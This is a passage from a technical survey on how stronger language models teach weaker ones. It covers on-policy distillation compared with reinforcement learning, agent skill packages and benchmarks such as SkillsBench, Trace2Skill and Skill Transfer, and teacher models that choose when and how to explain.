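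Most implementations look only at the token the student actually wrote. As *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) sets out, the score of that token is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student in the inventory task begins another query for a single item, with a token to which it gave a probability of 60% and the teacher gives 5%. The score is $\log(0.05/0.60) = -2.5$, and training makes the token less likely in that situation. A token to which the student gave 20% and the teacher gives 80% scores $+1.4$ and becomes more likely. These scores are right on average but vary a lot from sample to sample. Comparing the two models on the whole vocabulary is more exact, but *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that it takes a lot of memory when outputs are long. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*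 describes a compromise that compares them on only the student's most likely tokens.

The divergence is "reverse" because it averages over the student's choices instead of the teacher's. Say the teacher reads the stock with a bulk query half of the time and exports a report the other half, and the student uses the bulk query 99.9% of the time. The reverse divergence is 0.69. The forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's choices, is 2.76. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text reduces the forward divergence. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring the reverse form, which is that it discourages the student from writing things the teacher would be unlikely to write. A small student can settle on one good method instead of blending two badly. But the teacher has little influence over methods the student never tries, so developers often fine-tune the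 student on the teacher's solutions first.

These scores measure how likely the teacher would have been to write what the student wrote, not whether it is correct, so a mistake that the teacher shares can score well. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the scores as a reward for the student to maximize, and argues that developers have to check how reliable the scores are on the student's own attempts.

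On-policy self-distillation uses the same loss, with the better-informed copy of the student as the teacher. *LoOPSD* (2026) describes a variant whose teacher is the same model run along a different internal path. The variant uses reference answers only to select that teacher, not as part of its input.

### The Qwen3 comparison

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation directly with reinforcement learning. The Qwen team at Alibaba first fine-tuned an 8B student on its teachers' answers, then trained one version by reinforcement learning and another by on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and coding tasks. AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 questions a year, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

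| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, solved at least once in 64 tries | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.0 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

The student taught by on-policy distillation did better than the student that practised alone by reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence for the teacher, because the taught student used only a tenth of the computing time. On AIME 2025, the taught student scored 65.5 and the other scored 55.5.

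The report doesn't state whether the 1,800 hours include any of the time spent training the teacher. The possible teachers were Qwen3-32B and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, both of which had been through long training that included reinforcement learning. The Qwen team could spread that training time over six smaller models, but a developer with only one student could not. Bao and colleagues found that teaching by a same-size expert and reinforcement learning alone nearly tied, which also suggests that much of the saving depends on already having a good teacher.

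The Qwen team also claims that on-policy distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, because its score over 64 tries rose and the other version's didn't. But with 30 questions, the rise from 90.0 to 93.3 is only one more question solved, as is the rise from 83.3 to 86.7 on AIME 2025.

Other experiments also found that on-policy distillation can improve a student faster than reinforcement learning, but they show that the training can fail. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports training a 1.7B student that began at 10.0 on AIME 2024. A modified form of on-policy distillation raised its score above 41 within 150 updates, while reinforcement learning reached about 25 after 150 updates and 35 after 240. On logic puzzles about who is lying, ordinary on-policy distillation raised a 0.6B student's score at first, but the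 score collapsed midway through training. It then recovered but stayed below the teacher's 64.5, while the modified form brought the student above that score.

### Long tasks with tools

Nearly all these measurements come from mathematics, code and puzzles, where each attempt is a single piece of text. An agent also depends on tool results and may take actions it can't reverse. Researchers know far less about on-policy distillation for long agent tasks, but there are several reasons to expect difficulties.

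The teacher's scores become less reliable as the student's attempt goes on, which *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) calls supervision fidelity decay. The teacher has to judge each token after a history it would not have written, and the more that history differs from its own habits, the less reliable its predictions are as advice. For example, after seven single-item stock queries, even a competent teacher might rate an eighth as the most natural next step.

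The scores also compare the two models' probabilities only for the next token, so they don't measure whether an action eventually leads to success. A student could learn to write tool calls very similar to its teacher's and still run out of actions before finishing the restocking. Adding a verifier's pass or fail to the reward would address this, though only coarsely.

Corrections also help less when a mistake can't be undone, an effect captured by $u$ in Ross and colleagues' bound. If a student has three of its ten actions left and six items to restock one by one, even the best teacher can't finish the job, and the useful correction would have come several steps earlier. As a partial remedy, which Ross and colleagues already allowed for, the teacher can take some of the actions early in training so that the student spends less time in situations a better student would never reach.

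### How developers use distillation in 2026

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, a community article from July 2026, reviews the published training methods of several recent models. Developers still use large models to teach small ones, as Google did with Gemma 3, but the article finds that many now also use distillation to combine several specialist models into one.

Retraining a student on a teacher's answers and corrections solves a problem with training in stages, where skills from one stage tend to fade during the next. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 32B model scored 83.8 on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning on reasoning. Two further stages of more general training raised its score on a test of tool use from 63.3 to 85.5, but its AIME score fell to 81.4.

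To avoid such losses, a developer can make several copies of one model and use reinforcement learning to turn each into an expert in a different field. A single student is then trained in all the fields at once. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a routing function that sends each of the student's attempts to the expert in that field for scoring. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash were both trained this way, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialist teachers. The teachers are usually the same size as the student. In a related method, GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the model as the teacher to restore abilities that later training had weakened.

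Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses self-distillation for its Composer 2.5 model. It puts a hint about the desired behaviour into the model's context, and the model with the hint then teaches the model without it.

The fact that so many developers chose the same method is good evidence that it is practical, but weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives. The article describes what developers did and doesn't compare a merged student with a model trained on every field together. In these cases, reinforcement learning originally produced each expert teacher's skill, and distillation then moved it into a model that also has the other skills.

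### Style and ability

A long-standing objection to distillation is that students learn to sound like their teachers without becoming much more capable. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence for this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on a large collection of ChatGPT's answers, many from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general knowledge, the students did no better than before, and training on more of the conversations didn't help. One student gave a completely wrong explanation of a machine-learning algorithm in the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's.

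In the same experiments, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those of one factual test. A student trained on them improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The researchers concluded that imitating a specific ability is feasible, but that imitating all of ChatGPT's abilities would take an enormous and varied set of examples. Their overall findings are therefore a reason not to rely on modest amounts of general chat to train a student, or on how its answers read to judge it.

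Later students learned from long written reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 responses from its reasoning model R1. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* includes scores for R1 and one of these students, a 32B Qwen model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family that didn't learn from R1, is a rough baseline.

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 32B student of R1 | R1 |
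|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.9 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| BFCL v3 (calling software tools) | 63.4 | 53.5 | 56.9 |
| Multi-IF (following instructions in several languages) | 65.3 | 31.3 | 67.7 |

AIME answers are whole numbers, so an impressive style can't raise the score. A gain this large can't come from imitating tone alone, and the objection fails as a general claim about distillation. But the student is close to its teacher in mathematics and far below it at following instructions in several languages, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that students improve mainly at what their training data covers. The student's low score for calling tools may partly come from the teacher, which isn't strong at that either.

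A narrower question is whether retraining lets the student solve problems that were previously beyond it or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models on one attempt but fell behind when both had many attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that a base model solved on another test, so these weren't just lucky guesses.

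An example from Kim and colleagues shows how a model can do better on a single attempt but worse over many. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of solving each of two problems and a 0.3% chance of solving a third, while a second model has a 50% chance on all three. On a single attempt, the first model averages 60% and the second 50%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the second model is almost certain to solve all three, while the first has only about a 54% chance of solving the third.

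Yue and colleagues found that a 7B student distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. They concluded that a teacher can add reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning doesn't, although they tested only one distilled model.

Kim and colleagues agree that distillation can widen the range of problems a student can solve, but they dispute the explanation. DeepSeek's 1.5B student of R1 solved 21 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, while its base model solved 17. Kim and colleagues then trained their own student only on a teacher's solutions to problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. It also failed to solve seven of the 18 problems that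 the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. They concluded that new patterns of reasoning make a student more reliable, but only new knowledge extends the range of problems it can solve.

Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two. DeepSeek's student trained on about 800,000 responses and theirs on at most 30,000, so the amount and variety of training data may account for some of the difference. Kim and colleagues' results also weaken Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base model already has. If that were so, a base model should have learned nearly as much from its own correct solutions as from those of its reinforcement-trained version, but it gained 0.8 points from its own and 11.6 from the trained version's.

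*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two methods. It uses repeated attempts to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what the student can solve, gives a teacher's guidance on those, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new solutions reliable. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models all improved, whether they had one attempt at a problem or 256. Because the student had a teacher's help on the hardest problems, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have extended the range of problems it could solve. It suggests using the teacher on problems the student can't yet solve, since the student can learn the ones it sometimes gets right through practice.

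## Passing on written skills without retraining

Written skills work well when the developer can't access the student's weights, or when someone may later want to inspect or withdraw a lesson. Deleting a skill's folder removes one lesson, which is hard to do once the lesson has been trained into a model's weights. However, the student has to find the right skill at the right moment, and reading it uses some of the student's context.

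### What a skill package contains

A tool lets an agent do something, such as look up a stock level, but it doesn't come with directions for when to do so, what to try if the call fails or how to check the result. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, call this the procedural gap and define a skill as a package that fills it:

$$S = (M, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{C})$$

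$M$ is the main instruction document, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of supporting resources, and $\mathcal{C}$ specifies when the skill applies. For the inventory task, $M$ could be the advice to read all stock levels in one query, $\mathcal{R}$ could include a script that compares them with the thresholds, and $\mathcal{C}$ could be an instruction to use the skill for restocking jobs.

The Agent Skills *Specification* defines the SKILL.md format. The file must begin with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Optional folders hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. Anthropic's example is a PDF skill for Claude, which already understood PDFs well but had trouble filling in forms.

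An agent chooses a skill by its description, so a good skill with a vague description may never get used. According to documentation from the software company Solace, each description takes up about 100 tokens, so an agent with 200 skills installed uses about 20,000 tokens before it opens any of them. Zhou and colleagues list one sharing site with over 700,000 skills, and anybody who installs one has to trust that it isn't malicious.

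### How much skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and harness on 86 tasks from 11 fields. Each combination tried the tasks without skills, with curated skills matched to the task, and with skills the model had written itself. Over 7,308 trajectories, *SkillsBench* reports an average gain of 16.2 percentage points from the curated skills. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, perhaps because the models had already learned most of what a software skill would contain. The curated skills made the results worse on 16 of 84 tasks.

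These figures are close to a best case. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from tests in which somebody picked the right skill for the task and the agent had no memory of earlier work. An agent in real use has to choose from the skills its owner has installed. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), version 1.1 of the benchmark has 87 tasks, some new and some with altered instructions, so its scores aren't comparable with those from earlier versions.

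The skills that models wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points. *SkillsBench Review* takes this as confirmation that good skills require human expertise, but another experiment suggests that the models lacked practice. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a 122B Qwen model write a spreadsheet skill from its own knowledge. The model passed 27.7% of test tasks without the skill and 26.2% with it. After the same model attempted 200 other tasks and revised the skill based on those attempts, it passed 40.2% of the test tasks.

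To revise the skill, the agent first attempts all the practice tasks. Separate copies of the model then study one trajectory each and propose a change to the skill. A copy studying a failed attempt can open the files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a fix. If it can't explain the failure, it proposes nothing. Finally, the model merges the proposals, keeping those that recur across many trajectories and dropping those that fit only one.

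No teacher takes part in any of this, so a student with a verifier and enough practice tasks can write itself a useful skill.

### Telling, showing and coaching

Zhu and colleagues compared several ways for a stronger model to help write skills. In their main experiment, the student was Qwen3.7 Plus and the teacher, which they call the Educator, was the stronger Qwen3.7 Max. The tasks came in 22 families, with 155 test cases in total. Each family had one practice case and a public description of what stays the same across the family and what may change. In one family, for example, the agent recovers a database from its log of changes, and the cases differ in how the log is encoded and how badly it is damaged. Zhu and colleagues kept only families in which the untaught student had made some mistakes, so the results cover only tasks on which it had room to improve.

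In Socratic Skill Learning, only the student can run anything or edit files. The Educator can read the student's recent work and the draft skill, and after every ten tool calls it may explain something, challenge an assumption, diagnose an error, suggest a check or stay silent. The student can question the advice, test it or reject it. When the student finishes, a fresh copy of its model tries the practice case with the new skill, and the result feeds into the next round. After the third round, fresh copies of the student attempt the test cases with the final package and without the Educator.

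Zhu and colleagues compared this with four other methods. In expert authoring, the stronger model practices and writes the skill. In teaching after the attempt, the student writes the skill and the stronger model comments once per round, after the student has finished. The third is a version of Trace2Skill, which distills trajectories into a skill. The last, SKILL-KD, compares the teacher's trajectory with the student's, proposes rules based on the differences, and keeps them only if the student then succeeds. The score is the share of a case's checks that the student passes, averaged over families and three runs.

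| Method | Score | Gain in points (95% interval) | Cases with every check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0.723 | | 32.5% |
| Expert authoring | 0.728 | 0.5 (−5.5 to 6.6) | 40.4% |
| Teaching after the attempt | 0.748 | 2.4 (−3.4 to 7.9) | 40.4% |
| SKILL-KD | 0.751 | 2.8 (−1.6 to 8.1) | 41.7% |
| Trace2Skill | 0.761 | 3.8 (−0.5 to 9.0) | 39.1% |
| Guidance every ten tool calls | 0.801 | 7.8 (3.5 to 12.7) | 49.5% |
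| Guidance on unresolved questions | 0.805 | 8.2 (3.5 to 13.6) | 50.8% |

The last row is a schedule that provides the same kind of guidance with fewer tokens. The Educator gave a lesson in 73.0% of regular reviews in the first round but in only 16.1% by the third, while the average review used 5.3 times as many tokens because it had more history to read. In the lower-token schedule, each lesson opens an issue that states what to investigate and what evidence would settle it. The student can close the issue with a successful check, and the Educator returns only when an issue opens, changes or reopens. This reduced the Educator's token use by 61.7% without lowering the score.

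The expert tells the student what to do, SKILL-KD learns from the teacher's demonstrations, and the Educator coaches the student. The expert's skill helped little on average because it improved some families and hurt others. It raised the database family from 0.473 to 0.826 but lowered a family on sorting financial documents from 0.921 to 0.603. With the expert's skill, 41 of the 155 cases scored lower than with no skill, compared with 24 for coaching every ten calls. Every method, including coaching, lowered the score in a family on filtering bank transactions.

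The clearest comparison is between coaching and teaching after the attempt, because the student acts and writes in both. Coaching scored 5.3 points higher (interval 2.3 to 9.1) and used 21% fewer tokens overall. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to timing, because advice given during an investigation can still change what the student tests. However, timing isn't the only difference, since the coached student also gets more comments and the teacher can answer its reply.

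In one run, the student improved on the Educator's advice. The task was to find an error in a financial report, and the Educator suggested recalculating each figure from other entries. The student's first version flagged four figures when only one was wrong. After looking at the output, the student replaced the general arithmetic with relations specific to accounting, which isolated the real error. The expert's own skill still scored higher in this task family, at 1.000 to the coached student's 0.917.

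The ranking is less certain for other models. On ten of the families, coaching every ten calls gained 4.1 points for the Qwen pair, 3.1 for a DeepSeek pair and 8.2 for a Kimi pair. The DeepSeek and Kimi results come from single runs, and the DeepSeek interval is −4.6 to 13.0. Coaching beat expert authoring with all three pairs, but on these ten families the intervals for the difference all include zero.

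The study also lacks the most demanding control, in which a student would go through the same three rounds and write its own skill without an Educator. The closest substitute is Trace2Skill, which has no outside teacher in its original form. Coaching beat Zhu and colleagues' version of Trace2Skill by 4.0 points (1.5 to 6.5), which is probably a fairer estimate of the Educator's contribution than the full 7.8 points.

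### Why a strong agent's skill can fail a weak one

An expert that writes a skill may leave out steps that it takes without being told. *Skill Transfer* tests this possibility by giving a strong and a weak agent the same skill and the same harness, so that only the model differs. All the skills tested were public, including Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill, and all of them helped the strong agent. In six of eight set-ups, the weak agent did worse with the skill than without it.

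To find out where the two agents part ways, the researchers had a model turn each pair of trajectories into lists of typed steps. Every step gets one of six roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short tag for the particular technique. The researchers then measured how far apart the two lists are by graph edit distance (GED):

$$\text{GED} = \min_{\mathcal{A}}\,\bigl[\,D(\mathcal{A}) + U(\mathcal{A})\,\bigr]$$

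An alignment $\mathcal{A}$ pairs steps from the two lists without changing their order. A pair's penalty is 0 if role and technique both match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the technique matches and 1 if neither does. $D(\mathcal{A})$ is the sum of these penalties, and $U(\mathcal{A})$ is the number of steps in either list left unpaired. The distance is the smallest value of $D(\mathcal{A}) + U(\mathcal{A})$ over all alignments. Here is an invented example from the inventory task.

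| Strong agent | Weak agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: list the items | Setup: list the items | 0 |
| Execute: query all stock at once | Execute: query one item | 0.5 |
| Execute: restock | Execute: restock | 0 |
| Validate: read the stock again | (no matching step) | 1 |

The distance is 1.5. Leaving all seven steps unpaired would give a distance of 7, so the normalized distance is 1.5/7, or 0.21. In the worked example in *Skill Transfer*, each agent took five steps and the best alignment gave a distance of 4.0 out of a possible 10, for a normalized distance of 0.40.

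A second model, the diagnoser, sorts the differences into five types, because a single number isn't enough to work out what to fix. The weak agent may skip a step, do it less thoroughly, add a wrong step, do the right steps in the wrong order, or fail to open a skill that the strong agent used. In one spreadsheet task, gpt-4.1-mini's validation step checked only that the workbook had recalculated without errors. The model didn't reopen the file to look at the cells it had changed.

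The repair then runs in a loop on up to 20 practice tasks that the strong agent can solve. The weak agent attempts them with the current skill, and the diagnoser groups similar failures across tasks. A third model, the patcher, edits the skill. For example, it makes a skipped step a requirement with a clear test of completion, and it forbids a wrong step. If the same number of tasks still fail for the same reason in the next round, the patcher has to replace the instruction with a different kind of fix instead of adding more advice. If more tasks fail, it first has to undo or narrow the harmful edit. After at most six rounds, the researchers keep the version that scored best on 30 separate tasks.

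The table gives the pass rates on the test tasks. SpreadsheetBench consists of spreadsheet requests from online forums, OfficeQA of calculations from old US Treasury bulletins, and DABench of questions about data files.

| Test | Weak agent | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill | Strong agent, original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | gpt-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
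| SpreadsheetBench | gpt-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
| OfficeQA | gpt-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
| OfficeQA | gpt-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| DABench | gpt-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| DABench | gpt-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| DABench | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

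The adapted skill beat the original in all eight cases, by 4.7 to 23.0 points, but much of that margin only recovers points that the original had lost. Compared with no skill, the adapted skill gained 33 points in one case and 1.5 to 8.7 in the other seven. The smallest gain, for gpt-4.1-mini on OfficeQA, was one more correct answer out of 70.

The researchers also tested EvoSkill, a method that edits the skill using only the weak agent's own failures. The adapted skill beat EvoSkill in seven of eight cases, by 1.4 to 12.0 points, and tied in the other. The strong agent's trajectories therefore usually added something that the weak agent's failures didn't.

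The evidence is more mixed on whether the weak agents improved because they followed the strong agent's procedure. The adapted skill brought the two procedures closer together than any other method did in seven of the eight set-ups. But the original skill also brought gpt-5.4-mini much closer to the strong agent on SpreadsheetBench, reducing the normalized distance from 0.227 to 0.111, and the model's pass rate fell by 8.5 points. The same happened on OfficeQA. An agent can evidently go through more of the right steps and do them badly. The researchers acknowledge that spelling out the steps helps an agent that skips them but can't do much for one that can't carry them out.

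### Skills that start from a weak agent's mistakes

The strong agent, gpt-5.4, did better when the steps were spelled out. It passed 67.5% of the tasks with the original spreadsheet skill, and 76.5% and 81.3% with versions adapted for the two weaker GPT models. (The 81.3% figure can't come from a single run over the 200 test tasks, so it may be an average or a mistake.) The researchers suggest that the strong agent had been taking some of the unwritten steps inconsistently.

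*SkillMentor* (Bao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence about which direction of skill transfer between agents works best. The researchers trained a small mentor model to invent tasks that an agent fails but a stronger model can do, and then to write a corrective skill for each failure. A skill enters the agent's library only if it substantially raises the agent's score on that task. The researchers built a library for each of eight agents and then gave every library to every agent. These are some of the results, as percentages, on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps.

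| Agent using the library | No skills | Its own library | Library from Qwen3.5-9B | Library from Qwen3.5-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.4 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 23.1 | 32.0 | 24.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3.5-0.6B | 13.6 | 24.3 | 17.1 | 24.3 |

Every library was better than none, but the 9B agent's skills helped the 2B agent only a little. The 0.6B agent's skills worked for all four agents about as well as their own. Bao, Xie and colleagues explain that a weak agent fails in more ways, so its library covers more of the procedure. For example, the 4B agent's library had 42 skills, and the 9B agent's had 29. The source hardly mattered for the strongest agent, which scored between 40.3% and 41.6% with all eight libraries.

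Experiments with Trace2Skill show that this isn't a general rule. Ni and colleagues also used Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, which raised their 122B model from 27.7% to 48.3% but lowered a 35B model from 19.0% to 9.7%. The drop is consistent with the harm to weaker agents reported in *Skill Transfer*. Each model then revised the skill after studying its own attempts. The 122B model's revision worked slightly better than the 35B model's when the 35B model used it (30.8% versus 29.7%) and much better when the 122B model used it (69.8% versus 55.0%).

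One likely reason the studies disagree is that both skill-writing models in Ni and colleagues' study started from the same detailed skill, so the stronger model's version still contained steps it might not have thought to write down. The skill libraries in Bao, Xie and colleagues' study started empty and contained only corrections for what had gone wrong. In both studies the weaker agent gained from skills that had been tested against real attempts, and this testing seems to matter more than the strength of the model that wrote the skills.

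The harness also affects the size of the gain. The same spreadsheet skill raised the 122B Qwen model's score by 20.7 points in Ni and colleagues' experiment and by 4.5 points in *Skill Transfer*, which used a different harness and a different selection of tasks. A skill's published gain is therefore a poor predictor of its gain elsewhere, even with the same model.

### From one task to a different one

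*Skill Transfer* reports one test of whether the adapted spreadsheet skill helps with a different kind of job, answering questions about tables from Wikipedia. For gpt-4.1-mini, accuracy rose from 44.4% with the original skill to 69.2% with the adapted one, but for gpt-5.4-mini it rose only from 75.6% to 77.6%.

Ni and colleagues report a more dramatic result on the same kind of question. With a skill based on the 35B model's failures, the 122B model scored 57.65 points higher than with a skill the model had written from its own knowledge. The gain over Anthropic's original skill, which brought the model to 74.7%, was only 6.7 points. On the spreadsheet tasks it came from, the new skill added just one point.

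Both tests used tasks close to spreadsheet work. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between less similar tasks, using 11 models and three sets of office, app and data-science tasks. The agent had no teacher. It wrote one or more skills after each task, and before each new task it received the five stored skills whose descriptions matched best. One version of the agent wrote a single skill for the whole task, while another split the task into subtasks, such as logging in or finding a contact, and wrote a skill for each. They tested both versions with skills written as text and as code.

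The first three rows below give success rates on AppWorld, and the last row is the average over all models and tasks.

| Model | Whole task: no skills | Text | Code | Subtasks: no skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.3 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 26.4 | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.1 | 58.0 | 52.3 | 68.3 | 72.4 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.4 | 18.0 | 14.4 | 27.3 | 35.5 | 35.7 |
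| Average | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

On average, skills for whole tasks lowered success rates by 1.2 points when written as text and by 4.1 when written as code, while skills for subtasks raised them by 1.9 and 0.5 respectively. These averages are small and their confidence intervals overlap, but the effects on some models were very large. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell almost to zero when it had its own code from earlier tasks. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest model in the study, lost 10 to 16 points with whole-task skills and gained 4 to 9 with subtask skills, so a badly chosen skill can harm even a strong model. Qwen3-235B gained from every kind of skill.

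The subtask agent also plans and summarizes its work differently, which might have explained its better results. To check this, Feng and colleagues gave its skills to the whole-task agent, which then did better on all three sets of tasks than it had with its own skills. The advantage therefore comes at least partly from the skills. A record of how the agent once split a restaurant bill includes many details that are wrong for the next job, whereas a note on how to log in to the payment app is useful for both jobs.

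Feng and colleagues turned this idea into a score that a developer can calculate without running the agent. Let $c_j$ be the similarity between a skill and the $j$-th of $N$ task descriptions, as a text-comparison model measures it, and let $t_i$ and $t_k$ be two tasks picked at random. Then

$$\text{utility} = \underbrace{\Pr\bigl[\max_j c_j \ge \cos(t_i,t_k)\bigr]}_{\text{specificity}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\exp H\bigl(\text{softmax}(c/\tau)\bigr)}{N}}_{\text{abstractness}}$$

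Specificity is high when the skill is closer to at least one task than two random tasks usually are to each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance spreads over all the tasks. $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when the spread is perfectly even, and $\tau$ is a constant the researchers set to 0.1. "Restock the blue mugs in warehouse 4" would have high specificity and low abstractness, and "check your work" would have the opposite.

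The product of the two quantities predicted success, though neither did alone. The subtask agent succeeded on 22.8% of the tasks for which it had retrieved the lowest-scoring skills and on 31.0% of those with the highest-scoring ones. The agent might simply find better-matching skills for easier tasks, so Feng and colleagues split the library in half by score and reran the agent on the same tasks with each half. The higher-scoring half gave better results for both versions of the agent.

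## Fitting the lesson to the student

The same advice can help one student and harm another. Liu and Wu give the example of a skill that has an agent verify every intermediate result. This helps a student that loses track of its work, but a student that already verifies too often will run out of actions. A teacher that can tell these two students apart should be able to choose better lessons. Since at least 2023, researchers have been testing whether language models can do so.

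### When to explain and how to personalize

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had one language model explain questions to a weaker one. The student normally wrote its own reasoning before answering. When the teacher intervened, its explanation replaced the student's reasoning and supplied useful facts or a first step without giving the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, a small student scored 58% with its own reasoning and 63% when a larger model of the same family explained every question.

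The teacher did better by explaining fewer questions. It saw a few examples of how the student answered with and without help, and used them to predict the student's confidence in the correct answer to each new question. The expected utility of an explanation is the difference between the two predictions:

$$\hat{U} = \hat{c}_{\text{with help}} - \hat{c}_{\text{without help}}$$

If the teacher expects an explanation to raise the student's confidence from 40% to 70%, the explanation's utility is 0.3. The utility is about zero if the student would get the question right anyway, and negative if the explanation would confuse the student. Explaining only the 40% of questions with the highest utility brought the student to 71% accuracy, eight points higher than explaining all of them. The teacher was sometimes wrong, so explaining every question replaced some of the student's sound reasoning with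 bad advice.

These figures overstate the teacher's ability, because it ranked the questions using the correct answers. When it had to rely on its own answers, explaining a fifth of the questions raised the student's score by at most two points, or five with a much stronger teacher.

Personalizing the explanations mattered less than choosing when to give them. Saha and colleagues showed the teacher human explanations that had corrected the student's mistakes, and asked it to write similar ones. With a 65B teacher and a 7B student, this added 2.4 points. If personalization had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 9% of the time (p = 0.09).

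Some of the benefit carried over to questions that the teacher never explained. Over five rounds, the teacher added ten explained examples to the student's prompt, and the student's accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6%, up to four points better than with unexplained examples. When the student explained the examples itself, its accuracy fell as the rounds went on. As with any written lesson, the benefit lasted only while the text stayed in the prompt.

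A teacher can also use its predictions to harm the student. When the researchers had the teacher explain questions starting with those where it predicted its help would be least useful, the student's performance fell to the level of random guessing by the time 60% of the questions had explanations.

### Do language models reason about the learner?

A teacher could choose good lessons by a rule of thumb, without considering the learner. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do this, using a task from earlier research on human teachers. A learner moves down a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links, and collects the reward at each point it reaches. It knows only some of the links and takes the best route they allow. The teacher sees all the links and rewards, as well as the learner's route, and may reveal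 one link.

In one of their examples, the learner goes from point 0 through points 1 and 5 to point 8, collecting 0 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Point 5 also links to point 7, which is worth 3. The learner would have taken this link if it had known about it, so the teacher can infer that it didn't know. Revealing the link raises the learner's total to 6. Revealing the link from point 5 to point 9, which is worth nothing, wouldn't help.

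An optimal teacher applies this reasoning to every set of links $T_L$ that the learner might know:

$$U(x;\zeta)=\sum_{T_L}P(T_L\mid\zeta)\,\bigl[V(T_L\cup\{x\})-V(T_L)\bigr]$$

Here $\zeta$ is the learner's route, $P(T_L\mid\zeta)$ is the probability that the learner knows exactly the links in $T_L$ given that route, and $V$ is the reward on the best route available with those links. The teacher reveals the link $x$ with the largest expected gain. A much simpler rule, the reward heuristic, picks the link whose two ends have the largest total reward. Both rules pick the link from 5 to 7 here, so a teacher's choice on this graph can't show which rule it is using. On other graphs, the heuristic may pick a link that the learner already knows.

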